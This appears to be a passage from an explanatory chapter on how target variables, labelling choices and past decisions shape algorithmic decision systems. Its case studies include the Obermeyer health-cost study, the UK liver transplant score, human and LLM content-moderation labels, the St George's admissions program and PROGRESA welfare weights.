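- **Discriminant validity:** the measure does not track something else. If a measure of social class correlated perfectly with gender, it would not be measuring class.
- **Predictive validity:** the measure predicts related facts that its designers did not use to build it.
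- **Hypothesis validity:** the measure supports what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct, for example that people of lower social class tend to have worse health.
- **Consequential validity:** the effects of using the measure are acceptable. When schools judged teachers by test scores, some teachers taught to the test.

Passi and Barocas explain why accuracy on cases held back from training, the usual test in machine learning, cannot replace these checks. If police records undercount the crimes of one group, the held-back records undercount them too, so a model that reproduces the error scores well.

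People may also disagree about the construct itself, which Jacobs and Wallach treat as a dispute about values and not about measurement.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known failure of a proxy is the American health-care software mentioned in the previous section, which predicted patients' needs from their spending. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to roughly 200 million Americans a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the software's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get.

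The data came from primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

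At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and vital signs, which do not depend on how many diagnoses a doctor has recorded. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

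The software was nevertheless good at predicting costs. For an outcome $Y$ and a score $R$, the researchers tested whether

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R,\text{Black}]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R,\text{white}],$$

meaning that Black and white patients with the same score have the same average outcome. When $Y$ was cost, this was roughly true. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. When $Y$ was illness, it was false. The reason is that, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust and discrimination in medicine. A model that predicted costs perfectly would therefore still have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

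To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome each model predicted. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
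|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first row to the last, although each model did reasonably well on the outcomes it was not trained for. A developer comparing accuracy might therefore have thought the choice of outcome did not matter.

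The study's most quoted figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a different exercise, in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. They used the patients' actual illnesses, which no model can be given in advance, so the 46.5% is a benchmark. The table is better evidence of what a new target can achieve.

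The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned further improvements for a later version. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies the tool as Optum's ImpactPro and still lists its target as health-care costs. That entry relies on the 2019 study, so it does not show whether Optum adopted the new index.

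There were reasons to predict cost, since saving money was one of the programme's aims and sicker people usually cost more. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health need. It gives a mild condition the same weight as a severe one, and it misses undiagnosed illnesses, which people who seldom see a doctor may have. Obermeyer and colleagues note that finding the patients the programme would help most requires estimating its effect on each person, and that health systems avoid this by assuming that the neediest patients will benefit most.

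### The UK liver transplant score

In the health-cost case, most people could agree that the programme was for patients who needed care, but with donated livers, even the aim is in dispute. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* lists models that predict urgency, survival after a transplant, and survival benefit (the extra life a transplant brings). It also suggests quality-adjusted life years as a target for future research. These count a year in poor health as less than a full year.

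Until 2018, the UK offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. The National Liver Offering Scheme then introduced a national ranking which, for most patients, uses the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs the scheme, defines the score as

$$\text{TBS}=M_2-M_1,$$

where $M_2$ is the patient's estimated five-year survival after a transplant from the particular donor and $M_1$ is their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Both estimates are adjusted for risk factors. When a liver becomes available, NHSBT ranks patients of a compatible blood group and weight from the highest score down. Because $M_2$ depends on the donor, the order can change from one liver to the next.

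In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues built the two models from national registry data. They simulated who in a separate group of patients would have received livers under $M_1$ alone, $M_2$ alone and the difference between them, and compared the results with what actually happened. Ranking by $M_1$ favours people who will die soon without a transplant, ranking by $M_2$ favours people who will do well after one, and ranking by the difference gives weight to both.

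The five-year limit removes the main advantage of being young, because years of life after the fifth are not counted. Suppose a 25-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 60-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 37 years and the older patient 14. Within five years, the younger patient gains 2 (5 minus 3) and the older patient gains 4 (5 minus 1), so the older patient comes first. Age can still matter in $M_1$ if the model predicts that an older patient will die sooner than an equally ill younger one.

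After the UK's liver matching scheme began, livers moved from younger to older patients. Death rates on the waiting list became more equal across ages, and fewer patients died in the short term while waiting. Palak Trivedi, a hepatologist interviewed by the *Financial Times*, says in AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that no patient under 45 can score high enough for priority, however ill. The article also says that a 2024 study in *The Lancet* confirmed a severe bias against younger patients, which patient groups had warned about.

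Whether this is a bias depends partly on the aim. Someone who thinks everybody on the list should face a similar risk of death can welcome the more equal death rates, but someone who wants each liver to add as many years of life as possible will object that the score ignores most of the years a young patient stands to gain. Both people could accept the same forecasts. A five-year limit also has practical advantages, since earlier outcomes are easier to predict and check. Counting whole lifetimes would put many older patients at the back of the queue and could create bad incentives. Wang and colleagues mention a proposed American kidney score, based on life years gained, that would have made patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age more likely to get a transplant, and so given patients less reason to look after their kidneys.

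Patients with liver cancer die sooner on waiting lists than similar patients without it, but their livers often work better, and liver function matters most in predicting benefit. NHSBT uses separate reference patients for the two groups, with a bilirubin level of 22 for the one with cancer and 62 for the one without (bilirubin is a waste product that builds up as the liver fails). If a tumour would kill someone in four years and a transplant would cure them, the score counts only one year gained because of its time limit.

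Some of the criticism concerns the forecasts themselves. In the *Lancet* letter *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) called for algorithms transparent enough for patients and clinicians to understand the basis of a decision. NHSBT has re-estimated the models and simulated the effects of an update. It found inconsistent trends within and between the cancer and non-cancer groups, and examined how scores would change if the reference patients had joined the list in different years. The score in that work still stops at five years. Re-estimating the models can make the forecasts more accurate, but it does not address the complaint that the score leaves out later years.

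### The case against deciding by prediction

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that designers build many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems. Wang and colleagues argue that this is often a mistake. They call it "predictive optimisation" when a system uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. A college does this if it admits applicants with high predicted first-year grades, but not if it applies a fixed test-score rule or uses a model that copies its admissions officers' decisions.

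Wang and colleagues argue that predictive optimisation depends on someone's choice of outcome, and that in practice the chosen outcome always differs somewhat from what the institution cares about. The method appeals partly because it seems to take politics out of policy, since the best rule is whichever one most accurately predicts the outcome officials have named.

A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because she is moving to another city and the other because she is failing her courses. Tutoring could help only the second. Predictions can also depend on the treatment that people already receive. One hospital model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted, because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that gave these patients less care because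 of the prediction could have harmed them. Experiments can measure what a decision does to people, but they can take years.

Their other objections are that models are often used in settings unlike those their training data came from, that social outcomes are hard to predict, that errors fall unequally on different groups, that people cannot easily contest a decision, and that people change their behaviour to suit the model. For example, the health software company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool to predict sepsis, but outside researchers measured 0.63. Wang and colleagues collected 47 possible cases from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight of them. They found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in each.

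Wang and colleagues concluded in a 2023 draft that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify them before use. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they say instead that the concerns cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms". The newsletter Normal Tech presents their list of 27 questions, which campaigners can put to developers and developers can use to check their own work. The eight cases do not show how common the flaws are, because the researchers chose systems with especially serious effects and enough public documentation to criticise. Some of the evidence is also circumstantial.

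Defenders of prediction can reply that human decisions use proxies too. A welfare rule that treats income below a fixed line as need is crude, and officials may never test whether it reaches the right people. Before 2018, a British liver patient's chances depended partly on geography, which is hard to defend as a measure of need or benefit. People may also fail to correct a bad proxy. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, 19.2% of the patients enrolled in the programme were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of the software's score would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, while picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

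Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent and often biased. But they point out that institutions can test ordinary rules too, and that simple formulas people can work out by hand often predict about as accurately as machine learning.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who would reject software merely because it uses a proxy, but it doesn't show that a particular proxy is good enough. A single target can also repeat the same mistake for every patient in a country, while a hundred doctors will at least make different mistakes. But a written target is easier to inspect and change than a hundred doctors' habits, which is why the researchers could find and reduce the bias in the cost score. The useful comparison is between a proposed system and the practice it would replace, using outcomes that neither was designed to predict.

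### Comparing candidate targets

A designer can make much of this comparison before deploying anything, by ranking the same people under each candidate target.

1. Write down the aim in words, then list several recorded outcomes that could stand for it. Include different time horizons, such as two years and five.
2. Train a model for each outcome on the same people, with the same inputs and method, so that only the target differs.
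3. Fix the number of places and list who would get one under each model.
4. Set aside the people whom every model selects. Study those who gain or lose a place when the target changes.
5. Compare these people on facts that none of the targets includes, such as laboratory results, case notes or interviews.
6. Show the cases to the people who run the programme and to those it affects. Ask who should get the place, and record the reasons.

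Suppose a programme has 100 places, and predicted cost and predicted illness select 70 of the same patients. The choice of target then affects 60 people, 30 who get a place only under cost and 30 who get one only under illness. Average accuracy can hide this difference, since the patients both models select may dominate the figures. If the 30 chosen for illness have worse blood pressure and kidney function, and the 30 chosen for cost mostly had expensive but routine operations, the staff have a concrete reason to prefer illness as the target. The check in step 5 is a version of Jacobs and Wallach's predictive validity, and *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends it for target variables in general. *FairTargetSim* (2024) offers an interactive version for hiring, in which users define a good employee in two ways from real psychometric test data and see how the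 resulting models differ in fairness and performance.

Comparing how candidate outcomes rank people can miss a distortion that all the candidates share. Total costs and hospital costs may both understate the needs of people who cannot get to a hospital, so switching between them might change few of these people's rankings. People who never appear in the records are not ranked under either measure. A designer should therefore include at least one measure collected in a different way, such as a health examination given regardless of whether people have sought care, even if it covers only a small sample.

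## Labelling cases as facts or as judgements

Sometimes no recorded outcome can serve as a target. Nothing that happens after someone posts a comment shows whether the comment was abusive, so a forum that wants software to remove abuse usually pays people to label examples and trains a model on their answers. It can ask them for factual labels, which record whether a feature is present ("Does this comment contain obscene language?"), or normative labels, which record whether the case breaks a rule ("Does this comment break the forum's rule against obscene language?").

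Factual labels appeal to designers because they look neutral and large collections of them already exist. A designer can train a model to detect obscene language and then add the rule "if obscene, then violation". Logically, this should give the same result as asking about violations directly. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms*.

### An experiment with four invented rules

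The researchers wrote four codes modelled on real ones. Each listed three features, any one of which made a case a violation:

- **Clothing in an office or school:** high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt.
- **School meals:** high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
- **Dogs in an apartment building:** large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance.
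- **Comments on a forum:** negative remarks about sensitive characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language.

Each code came with 2,000 photographs or comments. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled them in separate groups. One group answered yes or no about each feature without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a worker's answers as a violation if any of the three was yes. Another group read the code, said whether the case violated it, and then ticked the features that justified the answer. Twenty workers from each group labelled each case.

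Deduction produced more violations in all four settings. On average, the share of workers whose answers amounted to "violation" was higher by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Balagopalan and colleagues also report the average size of the difference regardless of direction, which was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. These figures are weaker evidence, because two groups of 20 people answering the same question would also differ somewhat by chance.

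Workers judging violations also reported 11 of the 12 features less often than workers who were only describing. For example, they were less inclined to say that the amount of fried food was large, so they were not simply noticing a large amount and then excusing it.

The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of individual meals, and on 63% of the meals about which the factual labellers themselves disagreed substantially. They differed significantly on only 3.5% of comments, which is no more than chance could produce at the usual 5% significance level. The evidence that the groups labelled comments differently therefore comes from the small average shift, not from any particular comment.

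The researchers gave a third group the factual questions with some context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, or that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome". This tested whether the workers who saw a code had answered differently only because they knew more about the situation, since "high skin exposure" may mean one thing at the office and another at a party. The violations deduced from the third group's answers still differed significantly from the direct judgements. For meals and pets, the context made no significant difference to the factual answers.

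### How the labels affect a model

Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against direct judgements of cases held back from training. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% random noise to the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

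Suppose a forum has 1,000 cases. Deducing violations from factual labels gives 300, and judging the cases directly gives 150 of the same 300. A model that perfectly reproduces the deduced violations would sanction 150 more people than one that perfectly reproduces the direct judgements. Testing the model on more labels of the same kind would not reveal the problem, just as testing a model on more police records would not reveal that they undercount some crimes.

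When any one of several features is enough to violate a rule, a small difference in how often workers mark each feature produces a larger percentage-point difference in how many cases count as violations. If three features occur independently and workers mark each in 11% of cases, $1-0.89^3$, or about 30%, of cases have at least one feature marked. If workers mark each in 5% of cases, $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%, do.

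The verdict can also depend on whether the rule is applied before or after the workers' answers are combined. Suppose 40% of workers find a comment obscene but not threatening, and another 40% find it threatening but not obscene. If each feature is decided by majority vote, the comment is labelled neither obscene nor threatening and stays up, although 80% of workers saw a ground for removing it. Balagopalan and colleagues avoided this by applying the rule to each worker's answers before averaging. A company that buys a dataset with only one majority label per feature cannot do this, and the verdicts it deduces might be too lenient instead of too harsh.

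### Why the answers differ

When workers judged violations, they tended to give close cases the benefit of the doubt. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that the workers considered some errors worse than others. Getting a fact wrong only misdescribes a photograph, but wrongly finding a violation could harm someone. A worker who is 60% sure that a skirt is short would then call it short. But if the same worker considers a wrongful finding twice as bad as a missed violation, they should report a violation only when they are at least 67% sure.

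This fits the results, but Balagopalan says in MIT News' *Study* that the team did not test why the gap arises. They did test some rival explanations. Asking whether a case complied with the rule, rather than violated it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict.

People may also interpret a rule in light of its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment about a ban on shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean. Someone in brand-new shoes breaks the letter of the rule but does not defeat its purpose, while someone with bare and very dirty feet does the opposite. Experiments of this kind show that both letter and purpose affect whether people see a violation. A worker might therefore excuse a fairly short skirt that looks suitable for an office. But knowing the purpose cannot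 be the whole explanation, because the workers who received context still answered differently from those who judged violations.

The experiment has several limits. The workers lived in the United States or Canada, and nobody lost a home or a job because of their answers. The rules were short and did not depend on anyone's intent. MIT News reports that the team wants to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers, whose training might reduce the gap. The researchers also chose cases in which at least one feature was arguably present. Most comments on a real forum are probably easier to judge, so the gap across all comments may be smaller, but it could be just as large among the cases that people appeal.

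It is also unclear how many deployed systems have this problem. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that training on factual labels is standard practice. But companies disclose little, and the team could identify only a few examples, including software that checks clothing on construction sites.

### Whether direct judgement should be the standard

The extra 150 sanctions count as errors only if the direct judgements were right. Balagopalan and colleagues say the correct label is "arguably" the one people give when they judge violations, because automated systems are supposed to reproduce human judgement. But that label is also descriptive data. It records what some workers said after reading a rule, and using it as the standard requires a bridge premise.

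One such premise is that software should apply a rule as people already apply it. Human institutions often reach a verdict without first making separate findings of fact. Juries usually don't report such findings, and US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons. If officials have always given people the benefit of the doubt, those subject to the rule can reasonably object when software doesn't.

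On the other hand, labellers may give some people more benefit of the doubt than others. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that prejudice against protected groups is unlikely to explain the gap for meals and dogs. That is a good reason to think the gap has another cause, but it doesn't show that direct judgements of people's clothes or comments are fair. Factual labels also give people something specific to contest, such as the claim that a skirt was short. And leniency is sometimes a mistake, since a school that limits sugar to protect diabetic pupils may want to reject doubtful meals.

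If the benefit of the doubt explains the gap, a designer can make it explicit. The forum could keep its factual labels but count a feature as present only if 70% of labellers see it, instead of half. The institution can then defend or change that number, whereas direct judgements leave the degree of leniency to anonymous workers with no authority over the rule. A stricter cut-off reduces violations but may not clear the same cases that people would, so the designer needs direct judgements on at least a sample to check. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend testing every such model on normative labels from the setting where it will operate, and disclosing which question the labellers answered. Where the two methods still disagree, those responsible for the rule can examine the cases and decide whether the labellers were too lenient or the rule was too broad.

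### Disagreement among labellers

A designer must also decide what to do when labellers disagree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two aims. In "descriptive" annotation, labellers are encouraged to differ because the aim is to survey their own beliefs, as a researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs to do. In "prescriptive" annotation, all labellers apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines, which is what a company needs to enforce its content policy. They argue that most datasets were made without choosing either aim, and so neither survey opinion well nor apply one standard consistently.

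To illustrate the difference, one study divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

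$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The first group's 73.9% is less impressive than it looks because chance alone would have produced about two-thirds. A short definition did not help, so the detail in the guidelines seems to have made the difference. But high agreement shows only that the labels are reliable, and annotators could agree almost perfectly on how to apply an unjust policy.

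Disagreement between labellers also means different things under the two aims. When all labellers are supposed to apply one policy, disagreement shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the designer can fix either. In a survey of beliefs, labellers may disagree because they hold different opinions or because someone made a careless mistake, and the labels alone may not show which.

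Balagopalan and colleagues consider both of these paradigms factual, as they use the term, because even workers given the detailed guidelines were asked whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, not whether it violated a policy. The distinction is small, but it could matter if workers become more cautious when they know that a "yes" counts against someone. Detailed guidelines might make labels more consistent without removing the gap between facts and judgements.

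When people's beliefs conflict and a system has to give one answer, designers usually take a majority vote, which can hide minority views. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers choose explicitly whose views count. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment, from 0 for non-toxic to 4 for extremely toxic. The designer then specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men, with a certain racial and political mix. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the result.

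Modelling individuals made the predictions more accurate. The average error in predicting one annotator's rating was 0.61 points, against 0.90 for a standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries and analysed the juries that 16 of them designed. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original data, and they changed an average of 13.6% of the classifications. The changes tended to be on comments that annotators disagreed about more. Random pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time on the comments whose classification changed, and 37% on the rest.

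These changes show that the choice of labellers matters, but not that the new classifications are better. Gordon and colleagues warn that a designer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a platform could use a jury to avoid responsibility for its policy. The simulated jurors also never discuss a case or hear each other's reasons. And because the annotators rated toxicity instead of deciding whether to remove a comment, even a well-chosen jury may be harsher than the same people would be if they were applying a removal rule.

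### Labels from language models

Platforms increasingly use large language models to apply their rules, and they too must choose whether to ask for facts or for a judgement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from asking a model for one overall score to asking about separate criteria, because readers can't tell from a single score what it was based on. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives another reason, the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects the judgement of others. Both are good reasons to collect factual labels, but a verdict computed from the separate answers may still differ from the one people would reach.

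In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) compared verdicts computed from a model's scores with verdicts that models gave directly. GPT-4.1 scored posts from 0 to 10 on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into verdicts on offensive wording, harmful intent and practical help with causing harm. Under the formula for intent, a post is a violation if it scores above 3 for both harmful theme and approval, and its approval score exceeds its neutrality score by more than 2. A post that scores 6 for harmful theme, 5 for approval and 4 for neutrality therefore passes, because approval exceeds neutrality by only 1.

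Four other models then judged the posts directly, one criterion at a time. On a set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91% of the violations for offensive wording, but it was right on only 57% of comments overall because it also flagged many that the formula passed. For harmful intent, it found 25% of the violations. GPT-5.2's results were similar.

On wording, direct judgement was harsher than deduction, the opposite of the result with human workers. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues treat the computed verdicts as correct and chose thresholds that give a moderate reading of each criterion. Lower thresholds would have made the computed verdicts harsher. The researchers report that their main results held when they varied the thresholds, and that human annotators substantially agreed with the computed verdicts on a sample.

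Detailed instructions appear to help models as they helped Röttger's annotators. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models that process both images and text flagged fewer posts as the policy became more detailed, which brought them closer to human labellers. But *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that open-source models rated breaches of social norms as more wrong than people did, while Claude rated them as less wrong. A correction that works for one model could therefore make another worse.

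*NormWorlds-CF* (2026) gets its labels from a program that applies stated rules to stated facts. It avoids labels from language models on the ground that they would carry the models' normative biases into any evaluation. The program can do the labelling because the facts are part of an invented world, so nobody has to judge, for example, whether a skirt is short. For real posts, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) suggests using models to point a human moderator to the problematic passage and the relevant clause of the policy, and leaving the verdict on hard cases to the moderator. Models are good at finding such passages but can be inconsistent in their verdicts.

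A designer who lets a model give verdicts should compare how often the model and people find violations, as well as how closely their answers correlate. *Evidence of conceptual mastery* mentions earlier work that found very high correlations between the two. But suppose 20% of people see a violation in one case and 60% in another, while the model gives 35% and 75%. The model's figures correlate perfectly with people's, yet with a cut-off of 70% for sanctions, the model would sanction someone in the second case whom people would have let off.

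## Recovering an institution's values from its past decisions

Many institutions have records of thousands of past decisions about the kind of case a new system will handle. A designer can build software that copies these decisions by predicting what officials would have done. Or an analyst can try to infer the values behind the decisions, such as how much weight officials gave to benefiting a poor family relative to a richer one, and the institution can then decide whether to keep those values. Unlike copying, inference requires a theory of why officials decided as they did, and different theories can give different values.

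### Copying the selectors at St George's

In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied how he and his colleagues screened applications and wrote a program to do the same. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants on the written application alone, and about 70% of those who passed this stage got an offer. Franglen wanted to save time and make the screening more consistent. In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded the year's applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

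The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. High scores counted against applicants. A non-European name could add 15 points, and being a woman added 3 on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance in 1986. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls walking past an office where an administrator was using the program and asking him to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, an increase equal to the two penalties combined, so the man would have got an interview and the woman would not.

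Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination in Britain. In February 1988 the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report in *A blot on the profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial, that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school accepted the findings, changed its procedures and offered places to three people it had rejected.

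The Commission also criticised the staff. Many did not know what the program contained, and those who did had not reported the bias. It recommended that everyone who uses such a program in selection find out what is in it, and that no one have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted application forms to include a question about racial origin, because a school cannot tell whether it is rejecting minority applicants unfairly unless it knows how many applied.

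Franglen's test showed that the program copied the assessors closely, but not that the assessors were fair. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias. But it made the old bias much easier to prove, because Collier could change two entries on a screen and see the score change, which nobody could do with an assessor. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, where the assessors' reasons may simply have been harder to see.

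A copy of the assessors' decisions also doesn't show why they made them. Lowry and Macpherson mention two worries common in medicine at the time, that women would want time off for their families and that some overseas doctors spoke poor English. The worry about English could not excuse St George's, because applicants who used the standard form would all have had good English. But an assessor who wrongly thought some of them spoke poor English could have given the same grades as one who simply preferred white applicants. The first assessor needed better information, while the second was pursuing an objective that the school should have rejected.

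### Separating benefit from weight

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, offer a way to separate two reasons for putting someone first: the person would benefit more, or the policy counts a benefit to that person for more. The method applies to rankings, such as a list of households in order of priority for cash payments. It assumes that each household's position reflects how much society gains from helping it, plus some random error. For household $i$, that gain is

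$$\Delta S_i = w(x_i)\left(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij}+a\right).$$

Here $\Delta v_{ij}$ is how much the payments improve outcome $j$ for the household, where the outcomes might be consumption, health and schooling. The value of one unit of that outcome is $b_j$, and $a$ is the value of giving the household the payments, whatever their effects. The sum in brackets is the household's total benefit. The welfare weight $w(x_i)$ is how much a unit of benefit to this household counts relative to a unit of benefit to another, and it depends on characteristics $x_i$ such as income.

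Consider two groups and a single outcome, with $b=1$ and $a=0$. A household in group A gains 10 and a household in group B gains 4. If officials rank A first, then

$$10\,w_A>4\,w_B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_A>0.4\,w_B.$$

This shows only that A's weight is more than 0.4 times B's. The officials might favour A, treat the groups equally, or count a benefit to A at half the value of the same benefit to B. If they had ranked B first, the result would be much more informative, because B's weight would have to be more than 2.5 times A's. The bound also depends on $a$. If receiving the payments is worth 6 regardless of their effects, the totals become 16 and 10, and ranking A first shows that A's weight is more than 0.625 times B's.

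More comparisons can narrow the range. Suppose again that $a=0$, and that officials rank another household in group A, which gains only 5, below the household in group B that gains 4. Then $5w_A<4w_B$, so A's weight is less than 0.8 times B's. Together, the two comparisons put A's weight between 0.4 and 0.8 times B's.

This reasoning requires both households in group A to have the same weight even though they gain different amounts. If whatever makes the second household gain less could also lower its weight, its low position might be due to the lower weight, and the upper limit of 0.8 would no longer apply to the rest of the group. The method therefore needs some characteristics that affect benefit but not weight, which economists call an exclusion restriction. Without it, an analyst could explain any ranking by weights alone. An analyst who cannot defend this restriction can still assume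 part of the answer, such as equal weights, and estimate which values of the outcomes would then fit the ranking.

The estimation has two steps. The analyst first predicts how much each household would benefit from the payments, ideally using an experiment that assigns them at random. Comparing households that did and did not receive payments gives the average effect, and repeating the comparison for different kinds of household shows which kinds benefit most.

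The analyst then looks for the values of $w$, $b$ and $a$ that make the observed ranking most probable. The model treats the ranking as a series of choices. It picks one household from the whole list, then another from those that remain, and so on. At each point, the probability of picking household $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{\Delta S_i}}{\sum_{k\in R}e^{\Delta S_k}},$$

where $R$ is the set of households still waiting for a position, including $i$. With three households whose gains are 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is about 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. The random error allows for occasional mistakes, so a single odd placement does not rule out a set of values.

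### What a Mexican anti-poverty programme implied

Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20. To receive the money, families had to send their children to school or take them for regular medical visits, and nearly all did. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on characteristics such as family structure, language, occupation and housing.

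The government introduced the programme in stages, which created an experiment. Of 506 villages, 320 selected at random joined in 1998 and the other 186 joined in 2000. By November 1999, eligible households in the first group were consuming about 16% more because of the programme, and their young children had slightly fewer sick days. School attendance hardly changed on average. The effects varied between households, and consumption increased particularly sharply among indigenous households.

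The researchers then estimated the values implied by the ranking of 7,767 households, each with at least one child aged 5 or under and one aged 6 to 16. They let a household's welfare weight depend on five characteristics. Their exclusion restriction was that finer details, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in the household, affected its benefit but not its weight. This is plausible, but they could not confirm it from the ranking alone.

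The table gives the results on a logarithmic scale, where zero means a characteristic does not affect the weight. The first column of numbers comes from a version of the model that ignores differences in benefit, so it describes who ranked higher. The second takes benefits into account. The last comes from a 2023 survey that asked 429 Mexican residents how they would prioritise households.

| Characteristic | Ranking alone | Implied welfare weight | Residents' answers |
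|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.071 |
| Each extra household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the household head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | 0.004 |
| Household head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.065 |

The programme ranked indigenous households above otherwise similar non-indigenous households. If benefits are ignored, explaining this ranking requires giving indigenous households about 1.8 times as much weight. Once the model includes their larger benefits, their implied weight is about 16% lower than that of similar non-indigenous households (estimate −0.174, 95% confidence interval −0.225 to −0.042). The higher ranking alone is therefore not evidence of ethnic favouritism.

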